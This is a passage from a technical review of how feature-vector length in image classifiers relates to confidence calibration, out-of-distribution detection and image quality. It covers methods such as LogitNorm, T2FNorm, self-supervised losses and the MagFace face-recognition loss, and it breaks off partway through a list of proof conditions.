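Pixel values have an upper limit, so the theorem doesn't apply directly to photographs. To measure how much scaling was needed, the researchers multiplied images of random noise until a classifier was 99.9% confident. The median factor was 1.5 for a network trained on MNIST digits, 8.1 for one trained on CIFAR-10, and 28.1 for one trained on house numbers. When they then clipped the scaled pixels to the valid range, each ordinary network was still more than 95% confident on at least 98.7% of the noise images. Clipping turns faint noise into high-contrast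 noise, so a very strong signal was enough to produce near-certainty even with no object in the image.

Hein and his co-authors reduced the problem by training networks to give every class equal probability on noise images altered to make the network as confident as possible. For CIFAR-10, this cut the share of clipped images with more than 95% confidence from 99.9% to 3.4%. Without clipping, the network still reached 99.9% confidence, at a median factor of 45.3.

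These results are consistent with Kang and colleagues' finding that features shrink for unfamiliar images. Hein's experiment strengthens a fixed pattern without limit, while added noise or rotation changes the pattern and can weaken its match with the features the network has learned.

### Confidence and accuracy

Lower confidence is an improvement only if the classifier was too confident before. A classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy at every level, so that, for example, 80% of the predictions it makes with 80% confidence are correct. Researchers usually summarize miscalibration with expected calibration error. They group predictions by confidence, take the absolute difference between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the differences, weighting each group by its size.

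Park and colleagues show that adjusting feature length after training can correct a network's confidence. Dividing the features of a ResNet50 and a Swin-T transformer by a suitable constant improved calibration on ImageNet without affecting accuracy. This is almost the same as temperature scaling, which also divides the biases.

Training with softened labels also shortens feature vectors. Label smoothing, for example, moves a little of the target probability from the correct class to the others, which penalizes very large gaps between logits. In ResNet50, it reduced the root mean square of the feature values (the magnitude divided by the square root of the number of features) from 0.62 to 0.29, and calibration error fell from 7.4% to 4.2%.

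Two public versions of MobileNetV2 were both about 72% accurate, but the one trained with softened labels had feature values of 0.28 instead of 0.78, and its calibration error was 36.7% instead of 2.8%. At least part of the larger error must come from underconfidence. Confidence can't exceed 100%, so overconfidence alone could produce an error of at most about 28% in a classifier that is right 72% of the time.

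Feature length alone doesn't determine calibration. Training ResNet50 with Mixup, which blends pairs of images and their labels, gave feature values of 0.30, almost the same as with label smoothing, but a calibration error of 20.2%. The logits also depend on the lengths of the class weights and the angles between the features and those weights.

Some confident mistakes may even have unusually long feature vectors. *Feature Clipping for Uncertainty Calibration* (Tao, Dong and Xu, 2024) compared wrong and right predictions that a ResNet-50 made on CIFAR-10 with more than 95% confidence. Some features had much larger values in the wrong predictions, and the values varied more. The paper compared individual features rather than the length of the whole vector, but larger values in some features would lengthen the vector unless others were smaller.

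Capping every feature value at 0.23 reduced that network's calibration error from 4.34% to 1.10%, compared with 1.39% for temperature scaling. Temperature scaling did better in at least one case, a DenseNet-121 on ImageNet, where its error was 1.65% against 3.08% for capping. Capping shortens the feature vector but also changes its direction, since it reduces only the largest entries, so the improvement can't be attributed to length alone.

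### Classifiers with a fixed scale

Some classifiers exclude magnitude from their probabilities by design. They divide the feature vector and each class's weights by their lengths, drop the biases, and compute

logit k = s cos θ_k,

where s is the same number for every image. If s is 10, the example with cosines 0.8, 0.3 and 0.1 gives a top probability of 0.99 whether the original vector had length 10 or length 2. A corruption can then lower the confidence only by changing the direction.

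Magnitude can still carry information in such a network. In *von Mises–Fisher Loss*, Scott, Gallagher and Mozer (2021) trained classifiers with ordinary and fixed-scale softmax and measured how well feature length separated right answers from wrong ones. They used AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a longer vector than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is chance. On CIFAR-100, AUROC was 0.84 with a fixed scale and 0.66 with ordinary softmax. On CIFAR-10, it was 0.90 with a fixed scale and 0.84 with ordinary softmax, and on two sets of simpler images the methods differed by at most 0.01.

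Magnitude can therefore be a useful warning of errors even though it doesn't affect the output probabilities, so a correlation between magnitude and accuracy doesn't show that the network's confidence depends on magnitude.

Scott and colleagues then restored magnitude to the calculation by treating the feature vector as a probability distribution over directions. The magnitude is the concentration parameter, which determines how tightly the distribution clusters around its mean. They averaged the class probabilities over ten directions sampled from this distribution. A short vector gives widely scattered samples and therefore more even probabilities. Before temperature scaling, their method's calibration error on three of their four datasets was 40–70% lower than with the other losses they tested. After temperature scaling, ordinary softmax had the lowest error, so anyone with enough held-out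 images to fit a temperature may not need the more complicated method.

### Fixing length during training

Wei and colleagues kept ordinary logits for testing but removed their length from the training loss. They were trying to detect out-of-distribution images, meaning images unlike the training data, to which ordinary classifiers often assign high confidence. The usual loss is the negative logarithm of the correct class's probability, which training can reduce just by lengthening the vectors of easy images, as Ranjan and colleagues had noted. Their method, LogitNorm, divides the logit vector z by its own length before applying softmax:

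loss = −log [exp(z_y / (τ‖z‖)) / Σ_i exp(z_i / (τ‖z‖))].

Here y is the correct class and τ is a constant. With τ = 0.04, the value used for CIFAR-10, every normalised logit vector has length 25, so training can lower the loss only by changing the vector's direction.

In tests on a WRN-40-2 network, LogitNorm reduced the share of unfamiliar images that passed a confidence threshold set to accept 95% of familiar images. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data, this false-positive rate fell from 49.5% to 15.7%, averaged over six collections of unfamiliar images, while accuracy stayed almost the same (94.75% and 94.69%). With CIFAR-100, the average rate fell from 79.8% to 58.5%.

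At test time, Wei and colleagues computed confidence from unnormalised logits, so length could affect the result again. After ordinary training, the average logit length was 12.8 for CIFAR-10 images and 10.9 for house numbers, which were unfamiliar to the network. After LogitNorm, the averages were 1.48 and 0.49. Removing length from the loss had made logit length a much better way to distinguish familiar images from unfamiliar ones. Making the logits small was not enough to achieve this. A simple penalty on logit length gave averages of 1.90 and 1.74 and a false-positive rate of 57.6%, which was worse than ordinary training.

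The short logits badly damaged calibration. LogitNorm's calibration error on CIFAR-10 was 66.95%, compared with 3.20% for ordinary training. A vector of ten logits with length 1.48 can't give a top probability above about 0.35, but the network was right about 95% of the time. Temperature scaling reduced the error to 0.41% for LogitNorm and 0.66% for ordinary training, which suggests that LogitNorm's confidences were usefully ranked but wrongly scaled.

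Ding and colleagues later tested each training method with different logit scales, using a ResNet18 on CIFAR-10. Their own method, ELogitNorm, divides the logits by the feature vector's average distance from the boundaries between the predicted class and the others. If we ignore biases, dividing by either this distance or the logits' length cancels feature length, because doubling the feature vector doubles the logits and both divisors. The table shows calibration error as a percentage.

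| Training method | Unscaled logits | Logits divided by τ times their length | Logits divided by boundary distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.3 | 4.8 | 23.3 |
| LogitNorm | 58.7 | 4.1 | 52.3 |
| ELogitNorm | 26.7 | 4.7 | 1.8 |

Each network was best calibrated with the scale used in its training. The lowest calibration error, 1.8%, came from probabilities that hardly depend on feature length, so a classifier can be well calibrated on clean, familiar images without using magnitude. For the ordinary network, removing length made calibration only slightly worse. *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator* (2023) notes that dividing by length after training is equivalent to choosing a separate temperature for each image. This temperature cancels the one set by magnitude.

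Ding and colleagues also found drawbacks that the original experiments had not shown. LogitNorm concentrated the features in a few dominant directions, and accuracy fell on all three datasets they tested, for example from 77.25% to 76.34% on CIFAR-100. On ImageNet, LogitNorm reduced the false-positive rate from 51.5% to 31.3% for images very different from the familiar classes, but raised it from 65.7% to 68.6% for images that resembled them.

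*T2FNorm* (Regmi, Panthi and colleagues, 2023) fixes the length of the feature vector instead of the logit vector. During training, it replaces the feature vector f with f/(τ‖f‖), where τ is 0.1, so every vector that reaches the last layer has length 10. It does the same when classifying an image, but uses f/τ, without normalising, when checking whether the image is unfamiliar.

With a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the false-positive rate was 53.4% after ordinary training, 22.1% after LogitNorm and 19.7% after T2FNorm. After ordinary training, the average feature length was 6.16 for familiar images and 5.43 for unfamiliar ones, a ratio of 1.13. After T2FNorm, the averages were 0.90 and 0.15, a ratio of about 6.

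The best evidence that magnitude itself mattered comes from a test in which Regmi and colleagues normalised feature length during detection too. The false-positive rate rose from 19.7% to 48.66%. The network's weights and the images were the same, so the increase came from discarding length. The unfamiliar images were mostly different kinds of picture, such as textures and digits, so the result is evidence about familiarity and doesn't establish that length would respond similarly to blur.

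Ding and colleagues object that T2FNorm lacks confidence calibration and has not been shown to work with other detection scores. The second objection seems unfair, since Regmi and his co-authors report improvements with several other scores.

Direction alone can be enough for some detection tasks. *A Cosine Similarity-based Method for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2023) argues for using only the cosine part of the logit, and reports better detection when the average feature vector of each class replaces the class weights. Cook and colleagues divided each feature vector by its length before modelling how common different vectors are, because an excellent picture of a cat could otherwise look abnormal just for having an unusually long vector. With a ResNet50 trained on ImageNet, their score separated textures from familiar images with an AUROC of 98.2%, compared with 80.5% for softmax confidence.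 For photographs of plants and animals, it did worse than softmax confidence, at 81.8% against 88.4%. How much length adds depends on the training method, the score and the kind of unfamiliar image.

### Deserved and accidental drops in confidence

Models calibrated on clean photographs are often poorly calibrated on corrupted ones. *Quantile Adaptive Temperature Scaling for Confidence Calibration* (2026) tested several calibration methods on CIFAR-100 images corrupted at five levels of severity. Calibration error increased with severity for every method, and ordinary temperature scaling became much less effective under severe noise.

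*Sample Margin-Aware Recalibration of Temperature Scaling* (2025) similarly reports that using a single temperature for all corrupted ImageNet images tended to worsen the calibration of the vision transformer ViT-B/16. Choosing a temperature for each image from its margin, the gap between its two highest logits, improved calibration for every type of corruption. With weight vectors of length 1 and no biases, the margin is ‖f‖(cos θ₁ − cos θ₂), which depends on both magnitude and angle. The improvement therefore doesn't show which of the two the corruption changed.

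An experimenter could separate the effects of magnitude and direction by swapping the feature magnitudes of a clean image and its corrupted copy. Suppose corruption reduces the magnitude in the running example from 10 to 5 and changes the cosines from 0.8, 0.3 and 0.1 to 0.6, 0.4 and 0.1. Confidence falls from 0.99 to 0.69. With only the magnitude changed, it would be 0.90, and with only the direction changed, 0.88. These two drops don't add up to the full drop because magnitude and direction combine multiplicatively in the margin. The smaller magnitude halves the margin and the new direction reduces it to 40%, so together they reduce it to exactly 20%. In Murphy and colleagues' measurements, severe noise rotated the feature vectors so much that a change in confidence is unlikely to come from magnitude alone.

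Even when a drop in confidence comes entirely from magnitude, it may not match the drop in accuracy. Ordinary training can make the two match for the kinds of image in the training data, because the usual loss is lowest on average when the predicted probabilities match how often each class is correct. If the training set includes blurred images that are hard to classify, the network can lower its loss by giving them shorter vectors. Training doesn't guarantee the same match for corruptions that were missing from the training data.

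Dimming images in a network without biases is the clearest case of magnitude changing confidence by accident. Geng and colleagues tested such a network on ImageNet, and it kept its full accuracy of nearly 75% even when they multiplied every pixel by 0.0001. That factor also multiplies every logit, so with logits of ordinary size, the top softmax probability would be close to 0.001, about the same as a uniform guess over 1,000 classes.

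Averaging over different corruptions can hide such errors. Suppose a classifier receives equal numbers of dim and blurred images, all with magnitude 2, which gives 0.62 confidence in the running example. If it is right about 90% of the dim images and 34% of the blurred ones, its overall accuracy is 62% and its calibration error is zero. But its confidence is 28 points too low for the dim images and 28 points too high for the blurred ones. A single temperature can't correct both errors, because it would move both groups' confidence in the same direction. Researchers have to measure calibration separately for each kind of corruption to find these errors.

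## Why training ties magnitude to easy and familiar images

Ordinary training sets no target for the length of a feature vector, so any link between length and image quality must come from the loss function and the training images. Lengthening the vector of a correctly classified image lowers cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers. Losses based on cosine similarity don't depend on length, but each update still tends to lengthen the vectors. LeJEPA, a recent method for training without labels, tends to produce short vectors for images whose altered copies get different vectors. A short vector can therefore mean different things depending on how the network was trained.

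### When a longer vector lowers cross-entropy

Let f̂ be the direction of the feature vector f. Without biases, the logit of class k is ‖f‖ times w_k·f̂, so if y is the correct class, cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of that class's probability, is

L = log Σ_k exp(‖f‖ w_k·f̂) − ‖f‖ w_y·f̂.

Now keep the direction fixed and differentiate with respect to length. The derivative of the first term is the average of the values w_k·f̂, weighted by the softmax probabilities p_k. Therefore

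∂L/∂‖f‖ = Σ_k p_k w_k·f̂ − w_y·f̂.

We call w_k·f̂ the unit score of class k because it is the logit the class would get if the feature vector had length 1. A longer vector lowers the loss when the correct class's unit score is above the probability-weighted average of all the classes' unit scores.

If the network classifies the image correctly, the correct class has the highest unit score. An average can't exceed the highest value, so lengthening the vector never raises the loss. In the earlier example, with unit scores of 0.8, 0.3 and 0.1, if class 1 is correct, the derivative is −0.22 at length 2, −0.056 at length 5 and −0.004 at length 10. The loss keeps falling as the vector grows, but more and more slowly.

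If class 2 is correct instead, the derivative is 0.28 at length 2 and 0.50 at length 10. At length 10, the push to shrink the vector after a mistake is therefore more than a hundred times as strong as the push to grow it after a correct answer.

For some images, the loss is lowest at a finite length above zero. The derivative of the loss with respect to length never falls as the vector grows, because its rate of change is the variance of the unit scores, which is never negative. At length zero all classes are equally likely, so the derivative starts at the plain average of the unit scores minus the correct one. If the correct score is above the average but isn't the highest, the loss first falls and then rises. With unit scores of 0.5, 0.45 and 0.1, and class 2 correct, the loss is lowest at a length of about 4.9. If the correct score is at or below the average, the best length is zero.

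Conflicting labels also limit the best length. Suppose many training images share a feature direction that scores 0.5 for class 1, 0.45 for class 2 and 0.1 for class 3, and 60% of them are labeled class 1 and 40% class 2. Their average loss is lowest at a length of about 12. If all of them were labeled class 1, the loss would keep falling as the length grew. Length can therefore reflect aleatoric uncertainty about the class, but it doesn't have to, because training could instead change the directions to bring the top two scores closer together. A large network can also learn each ambiguous training image's label separately, and then greater length lowers the loss for all of them.

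Yu, Shin and colleagues (2022) explain in *Block Selection Method for Using Feature Norm in Out-of-distribution Detection* that training with cross-entropy lengthens both the feature vectors and the class weights, because the target probability is 1 for every training image. The derivative supports what Ranjan and colleagues noticed about easy images, but it applies only to images in the training set. The length of a new image's vector depends on how the trained weights happen to respond to it.

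### Why cosine losses lengthen vectors

Many networks learn without labels, through self-supervised learning. Software makes two altered copies, or views, of each photograph, for example by cropping, recolouring or blurring it. Training raises the cosine similarity between the views' feature vectors. The SimCLR method also lowers the similarity between views of different photographs. The SimSiam method only raises the similarity between matching views, and it applies the gradient to just one view of each pair to avoid giving every image the same vector.

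Cosine similarity doesn't depend on length, so its gradient must be perpendicular to the vector. The size of the gradient follows from geometry. Let φ be the angle between a vector z and the vector of the other view. Moving the tip of z sideways by a small distance δ turns it by δ/‖z‖ radians, and turning it changes the cosine by sin φ per radian. The size of the gradient is therefore

sin φ / ‖z‖.

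*On the Importance of Embedding Norms in Self-Supervised Learning* (Draganov, Vadgama and colleagues, 2025) proves this result and extends it to SimCLR's loss, whose gradient is also perpendicular to the vector and inversely proportional to its length.

By Pythagoras' theorem, a perpendicular step always lengthens the vector. If γ is the learning rate, which sets the size of each step, the squared length becomes

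‖z‖² + γ² sin²φ / ‖z‖².

Suppose z is (6, 8) and the other view's vector points along (1, 0). The cosine similarity is 0.6, sin φ is 0.8 and z has length 10, so the gradient has size 0.08. The part of (1, 0) perpendicular to z is (0.64, −0.48), and dividing it by the length of z gives (0.064, −0.048). With a learning rate of 10, the step moves z to (6.64, 7.52), which raises the cosine similarity from 0.6 to 0.66 and the length from 10 to 10.03.

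If z had started at (1.5, 2), which has the same direction but a quarter of the length, the step would have moved it to (4.06, 0.08), increasing its length from 2.5 to 4.06 and its cosine similarity to almost 1.

Long vectors therefore change direction slowly. Draganov and colleagues prove that when both vectors have length ρ, one step raises their cosine similarity by less than 2γ sin²φ/ρ², so doubling the length cuts this bound to a quarter. Growth also slows as vectors get longer. If the angle stayed the same, length would eventually grow as the fourth root of the number of steps, so doubling it would take sixteen times as many steps.

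This arithmetic suggests that hard images should have longer vectors than easy ones, because a hard image whose views stay far apart has a larger sin φ and gains more length at each step. Draganov and colleagues explain the longer vectors of easy images by how common those images are. Dense regions of the feature space, where many images have similar vectors, receive the most updates, so vectors there grow the most. This makes sense if an update for one image also lengthens the vectors of similar images, which can happen because the network computes them all with the same weights.

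Draganov and colleagues tested this explanation in a simulation without pictures. They sampled 4,000 points around four centres on a sphere, converted them into lists of 64 numbers with a random matrix, and trained a two-layer network to bring points from the same group together. Points in dense regions of the output had longer vectors. When they made the groups unequal, with about half of the samples in one group, a quarter in the next, and so on, the more common groups had longer vectors on average. This is direct evidence that frequency affects length, though only in a toy network. They leave open whether anyone can prove a bound that links the length of an image's vector to the network's accuracy on that image or to the image's distance from the training data.

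### Weight decay and shared weights

Real training usually includes weight decay, which shrinks all the weights slightly at every step and so tends to shorten the feature vectors. In experiments by Draganov and colleagues, SimCLR's vectors kept growing without weight decay. A suitable amount gradually shortened the vectors and improved accuracy, while too much made training collapse.

SimSiam's vectors could shrink even without weight decay. Draganov and colleagues attribute this to the shared weights, which may not be able to move every vector along its own gradient at once. An update is guaranteed to lengthen a vector only when that vector can move independently of the others. In a whole network, updates tend to lengthen vectors, but other effects can outweigh this tendency.

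Length still has a large effect on how fast these networks learn. Dividing all of SimSiam's starting weights by 9, so that its vectors started out short, raised accuracy after 500 passes through ImageNet-100 (a 100-class subset of ImageNet) from 62.0% to 67.2%. On a version of CIFAR-10 with very unequal class sizes, the same change raised accuracy from 47.0% to 61.7%.

The side effect of cosine updates may also be why magnitude predicted errors in the fixed-scale classifiers that Scott and colleagues trained.

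### Familiarity, accuracy and human disagreement

Draganov and colleagues tested whether length reflects familiarity by training SimCLR and SimSiam on CIFAR-10 and measuring feature lengths on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes. New CIFAR-10 images had slightly shorter vectors than the training images, and CIFAR-100 images had much shorter ones. When the networks were trained on CIFAR-100 instead, CIFAR-100 images had longer vectors than CIFAR-10 images.

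The photographs were the same in both cases, so their sharpness and contrast can't explain why their vectors were relatively long in one network and relatively short in the other. The result supports the familiarity interpretation. It also fits the idea that length reflects how well an image matches learned patterns, since those patterns depend on the training data too.

The researchers also divided the images into up to 20 bands by vector length and measured accuracy in each band. Their classifier labelled each image according to the images with the most similar vectors. Accuracy rose steadily with length for both methods on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-100. The classifier used cosine similarity, which ignores length, so this relationship wasn't built into the test.

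Draganov and colleagues also compared vector length with human disagreement, using CIFAR-10H, which records about 50 people's answers for each CIFAR-10 test image. They measured disagreement by the entropy of these answers, which is zero when everyone chooses the same class. People disagreed less about images with longer vectors. In related datasets where several people labelled each training image, the consensus label was also more often correct for images with longer vectors.

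SimCLR and SimSiam don't use labels, so they couldn't have learned the disagreement from people's answers. If people can't agree whether a small picture shows a cat or a dog, the picture may not contain enough information to tell, so this result is some of the best evidence that length reflects aleatoric uncertainty. But the pictures people disagree about may also be faint, cluttered or unusual, and the comparison didn't control for those properties. It also averaged over bands, which can show a clear trend even if length predicts disagreement poorly for individual images.

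### Short vectors for ambiguous images

LeJEPA, another self-supervised method, provides a more direct link between length and ambiguity. Unlike SimCLR, it compares feature vectors without dividing them by their lengths. *LeJEPA Features Are Not Isotropic, and Should Not Be* (Das and Chaudhari, 2026) analyses the two terms of its loss. The alignment term is the average squared distance between each view's vector and the mean vector for that photograph. On its own, this term would be lowest if every vector were zero. The second term prevents that by pushing the distribution of vectors towards a standard Gaussian, which spreads equally in every direction. In 256 dimensions, nearly all of a standard Gaussian lies about √256 = 16 from the origin.

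Suppose all the views of image i have the same length ρ_i. Each view's vector is then ρ_i times its direction, so its difference from the mean is also proportional to ρ_i. Squaring the differences and adding them up gives an alignment term proportional to

Σ_i ρ_i² D_i, where D_i = Σ_v ‖û_i^v − ū_i‖².

Here û_i^v is the direction of view v, and ū_i is the average of those directions. D_i measures how much the directions differ across views. With two views, it equals 1 minus their cosine similarity.

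For example, suppose the views of a clear photograph have a cosine similarity of 0.8, so their disagreement is 0.2, while the views of an ambiguous photograph have a similarity of 0.2 and a disagreement of 0.8. Suppose also that one photograph's vectors must have length 15 and the other's length 17.

| | Clear photograph | Ambiguous photograph | Sum of ρ²D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous one longer | 15² × 0.2 = 45.0 | 17² × 0.8 = 231.2 | 276.2 |
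| Clear one longer | 17² × 0.2 = 57.8 | 15² × 0.8 = 180.0 | 237.8 |

Both arrangements use the same two lengths, but the loss is lower when the ambiguous photograph has the shorter vectors. Das and Chaudhari extend this to any number of images, proving that for a fixed set of lengths, the alignment term is lowest only if images with more disagreement never have longer vectors than images with less.

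The formula assumes that all the views have the same length, which is only approximately true. In one of the paper's networks with 256-dimensional vectors, the formula came within 5% of the actual alignment term for 97% of the images.

The second term of LeJEPA's loss pushes feature vectors toward a Gaussian distribution, in which length would be independent of direction. This conflicts with the first term, and Das and Chaudhari found that the second term is too weak in practice to enforce independence. In trained LeJEPA networks, vectors were shorter when an image's views disagreed more, and when the image's vector was at a larger angle from its class average.

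They replaced the second term with PolarReg, which controls the overall distribution of lengths and the angles between images' vectors, but lets length depend on direction. Allowing this dependence seems to help slightly, since accuracy on ImageNet-100 fell from 81.0% to 80.0% when they added a penalty for it to an early version.

With this loss, the uncertainty interpretation concerns whether another view of the same photograph would have the same direction, not whether the photograph is clear. A sharp picture of a crowded desk may have a large D because one crop contains a cup and another a keyboard, while a slightly blurred picture of a single dog may have a small D.

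View disagreement is still related to how easy an image is to classify. Das and Chaudhari trained a linear classifier on the features of a PolarReg network and tested it on the ImageNet validation images with the largest feature magnitudes. Accuracy rose steadily as they kept fewer images, from 76.7% on the full set to 91.8% on the top 10% by magnitude.

### Which corruptions shorten the vector

Das and Chaudhari also used the same network's feature magnitude to detect corrupted and unfamiliar images. The table gives the AUROC for distinguishing each set of these images from ordinary ImageNet validation images by their shorter feature vectors.

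| Test images | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Gaussian blur, standard deviation 1 pixel | 0.50 |
| Gaussian blur, standard deviation 4 pixels | 0.76 |
| Contrast reduced to 50% | 0.50 |
| Contrast reduced to 10% | 0.76 |
| Each 4 × 4 block of pixels averaged | 0.90 |
| Each 8 × 8 block of pixels averaged | 0.99 |
| Galaxies | 0.80 |
| Aerial scenes | 0.81 |
| Chest X-rays | 0.82 |
| Abdominal CT scans | 0.91 |
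| Retina images | 0.95 |

Magnitude detected heavy block averaging almost perfectly but completely missed mild blur and halved contrast. Das and Chaudhari suggest that training may have made the network insensitive to such changes. Training blurred each view with probability 0.5, using standard deviations between 0.1 and 2 pixels, and randomly changed brightness, contrast and colour with probability 0.8. Training a network to give similar vectors to views of the same photograph teaches it to ignore the differences between them. The results fit this explanation, since the undetected blur was within the training range and the stronger blur was outside it. Retraining the network without blur would test the explanation directly.

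If the explanation is correct, whether magnitude works as a quality score depends on how the network is trained. Training it to treat blurred and sharp copies of an image as the same would make it less likely to give slightly blurred images short vectors.

Halving an image's contrast cuts the variance of its pixel values to a quarter, but it didn't shorten the vectors overall, so magnitude doesn't simply follow the energy of the input, at least in this network. Reducing contrast to 10% did shorten many vectors, even though people could probably still recognise most of the pictures. That could be because the signal was weaker or because such faint pictures were rare in training.

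Lost detail alone doesn't easily explain why block averaging was much easier to detect than Gaussian blur. Averaging over a square 8 pixels wide spreads each pixel's brightness with a standard deviation of about 2.3 pixels, compared with 4 pixels for the blur. Block averaging also produces a grid of artificial edges that ordinary photographs don't contain, so the network may have responded to this unfamiliar pattern as well as to the missing detail.

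### Unfamiliar photographs with long vectors

If magnitude measured familiarity in every network, unfamiliar images would tend to have short vectors in all of them. *Understanding the Feature Norm for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Park, Chai and colleagues, 2023) defends a broad version of this idea. It argues that the feature norm is equivalent to the confidence of a classifier hidden inside the network and is typically smaller for unfamiliar inputs.

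A feature vector's length can act as a classifier's score because it equals the vector's dot product with its own direction. For example, (6, 8) has length 10, and (6, 8)·(0.6, 0.8) = 10. Length is therefore the logit of an imaginary class whose weight vector has length 1 and points in the same direction as the feature vector. No other class with a weight vector of length 1 could have a higher logit. But this equality holds for every vector, including the one a face network produces for a seashell, so it can't show that unfamiliar images have shorter vectors, which only measurements can establish.

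Müller and Hein (2025), in *Mahalanobis++*, dispute the general claim. They say that Park, Chai and colleagues relied mostly on simple networks trained for a very long time. Müller and Hein tested a range of ready-made ImageNet classifiers and found that natural photographs of unfamiliar things often had longer vectors than ImageNet photographs. The unfamiliar ones came from NINCO, a collection checked to exclude images from ImageNet's classes. Noise and other artificial patterns tended to have short vectors.

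This is evidence against treating short vectors as a general sign of unfamiliarity. A sharp photograph of an unknown animal may contain fur, eyes and edges that strongly activate features learned from other animals, and nothing in cross-entropy training pushes the vector for such an image to be short. Müller and Hein suggest that plain-colour images have short vectors because their lack of variation produces small activations. Noise contains plenty of variation, so its short vectors need a different explanation, such as the poor match with learned patterns that Kang and colleagues measured.

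Müller and Hein studied a different detection method, the Mahalanobis distance. It measures how far an image's feature vector lies from the nearest class average, after allowing for how much the features usually vary in each direction. The method classifies images far from every class average as unfamiliar. For many networks, vectors close to the origin had small distances whatever the image showed, so unfamiliar images with short vectors passed as familiar. In one network, SwinV2-B, all of the unfamiliar images passed as familiar when the researchers halved the lengths of their vectors, and none did when they doubled the lengths.

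Dividing every vector by its length before computing the distance made detection more reliable. With the threshold set to accept 95% of familiar images, the share of unfamiliar NINCO images that were also accepted fell from 53.8% to 42.9%, averaged over 44 networks. Discarding length made detection less reliable for Regmi and colleagues, whose training method left unfamiliar images with very short vectors.

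A comparison between two vision transformers supports this conclusion. They had the same architecture and started from the same pretrained network, but their final training used different learning rates and image alterations. Feature lengths varied little in the first network and strongly in the second, both within and between classes. Normalising length slightly hurt the first but helped the second. Since both networks were tested on the same images, the difference must come from their final training.

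A difference in training loss may explain why Müller and Hein's results conflict with the CIFAR results from Draganov and colleagues. The networks in the CIFAR study learned by comparing views of images, while Müller and Hein mostly tested classifiers trained with labels. The two studies also used different datasets and architectures, so we can't tell from them whether the loss is responsible.

### The answer depends on the layer

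Even within one network, unfamiliar images can have strong features at one layer and weak ones at another. Yu and colleagues trained a ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 and compared its last two blocks of layers. Unfamiliar images often activated the filters in the last block strongly, so feature magnitude separated them poorly from familiar images. They produced smaller magnitudes in the block before it, where the separation was much clearer.

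Their measure differs slightly from the length of the final feature vector. Each filter in a block produces a grid of values. They replace negative values with zero, compute the length of each grid, and average the lengths.

To choose a block without using any unfamiliar images, Yu and colleagues cut each training photograph into a 3 × 3 grid and shuffled the pieces. Shuffling keeps almost all the pixel values but breaks up the object, so a block with a larger magnitude for the original must be sensitive to how the parts are arranged. They chose the block with the highest average ratio of the original's magnitude to the shuffled copy's. This was the next-to-last block in ResNet18 and in WRN28, a wider network, but the last block in two of the three ImageNet networks they tested.

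The method worked well on some collections and poorly on others. With WRN28, only 3.8% of house-number images passed a threshold that accepted 95% of CIFAR-10 images, but 48.7% of photographs of places did. With ResNet18, 62.5% of the place photographs passed, slightly more than the 60.7% that passed with softmax confidence.

Yu and colleagues attribute the difference to visual complexity. House numbers are simpler than CIFAR-10 photographs and activate the network less from its early layers onwards, while photographs of places are about as complex as the training images. If they are right, part of the method's success comes from detecting simple images, whether or not the network has seen anything like them.

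## Face-recognition losses that build quality into magnitude

Two losses for face recognition, MagFace (2021) and AdaFace (2022), are designed to use the link between vector length and image quality, which the training methods in the previous section produce only as a side effect. MagFace trains the network to give longer vectors to faces that it recognises easily. AdaFace uses the lengths to decide which hard images should influence training most, but doesn't train the lengths themselves. Both build on an earlier loss, ArcFace.

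### ArcFace's angular margin

*ArcFace* (Deng, 2018) starts from a classifier whose logit for person k is s cos θ_k, where s is a fixed scale and θ_k is the angle between the feature vector and that person's centre. The last layer's weights for each person act as the centre. ArcFace adds a constant margin m to the angle for the correct person y, which changes that person's logit to s cos(θ_y + m) and leaves the other logits the same.

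Typical values are 64 for s and 0.5 radians, about 29°, for m. A face 40° from its own centre then gets a logit of 23 instead of 49, as if it were 69° away. To lower the loss, training has to move the face closer to its own centre or further from the others. The margin applies only during training.

The ArcFace loss does not depend on feature length, and it applies the same margin to sharp and blurred portraits. Meng, Zhao and colleagues (2021) object in *MagFace* that a blurred portrait can therefore end up near the centre of that person's features and a sharp one near the edge. They also worry that hard, noisy images get too much weight because they rarely satisfy the margin.

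### How MagFace sets the margin from length

MagFace replaces the constant margin with a function m(a) of the feature vector's length a, and adds a second function g(a), called a regulariser. The loss for one image is

L = −log [e^(s cos(θ_y + m(a))) / (e^(s cos(θ_y + m(a))) + Σ_{j≠y} e^(s cos θ_j))] + λ g(a),

where λ sets the weight of the regulariser. Meng and colleagues assume that lengths lie between 10 and 110, and use

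m(a) = l_m + (u_m − l_m)(a − 10)/100 and g(a) = 1/a + a/110².

The margin therefore rises in a straight line from l_m at length 10 to u_m at length 110, while g falls steeply at first and levels off at 110. In the paper's tuning tests, the best results came from margins of 0.40 to 0.80 radians, with λ at 35. The table uses these values.

| Length a | Margin m(a), radians | Margin, degrees | g(a) | 35 × g(a) |
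|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.40 | 22.9 | 0.101 | 3.53 |
| 20 | 0.44 | 25.2 | 0.052 | 1.81 |
| 40 | 0.52 | 29.8 | 0.028 | 0.99 |
| 110 | 0.80 | 45.8 | 0.018 | 0.64 |

Lengthening a vector from 20 to 40 lowers the regulariser by 0.82 but makes the margin about 4.6° larger. Whether this reduces the total loss depends on how close the face is to its centre. Suppose that all the other people in the training data together contribute as much to the loss as one person with a logit of 20. Lengthening the vector then lowers the total loss from 1.81 to 1.11 for an easy face, 40° from its centre, but raises it from 5.50 to 9.65 for a harder face, 50° from its centre.

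The margins varied much less than the bounds allow. On the training images they ranged from 0.46 to 0.53 radians, which corresponds to lengths of about 25 to 42, and averaged 0.50, the same as ArcFace's constant margin.

### Why each training image has one best length

In their supplement, Meng and colleagues prove that when the vector's direction is fixed, exactly one length between the bounds minimises the loss (convergence). They also prove that this length increases as the face gets closer in angle to its own centre and as it gets further from everyone else's (monotonicity).

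Both follow from the derivative of the loss with respect to length,

∂L/∂a = s m′(a) (1 − P) sin(θ_y + m(a)) + λ g′(a),

where P is the probability of the correct person, calculated with the margin. The first term is positive and favours shorter vectors, because a shorter vector has a smaller margin. The second is negative below the upper bound and favours longer ones.

The proof needs four conditions:

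- The margin m(a) is increasing and convex, with a slope of at most some number K.
- The regulariser g(a) is strictly convex, and its slope is zero at the upper bound.
- The weight λ is at least sK/(−g′(10)).
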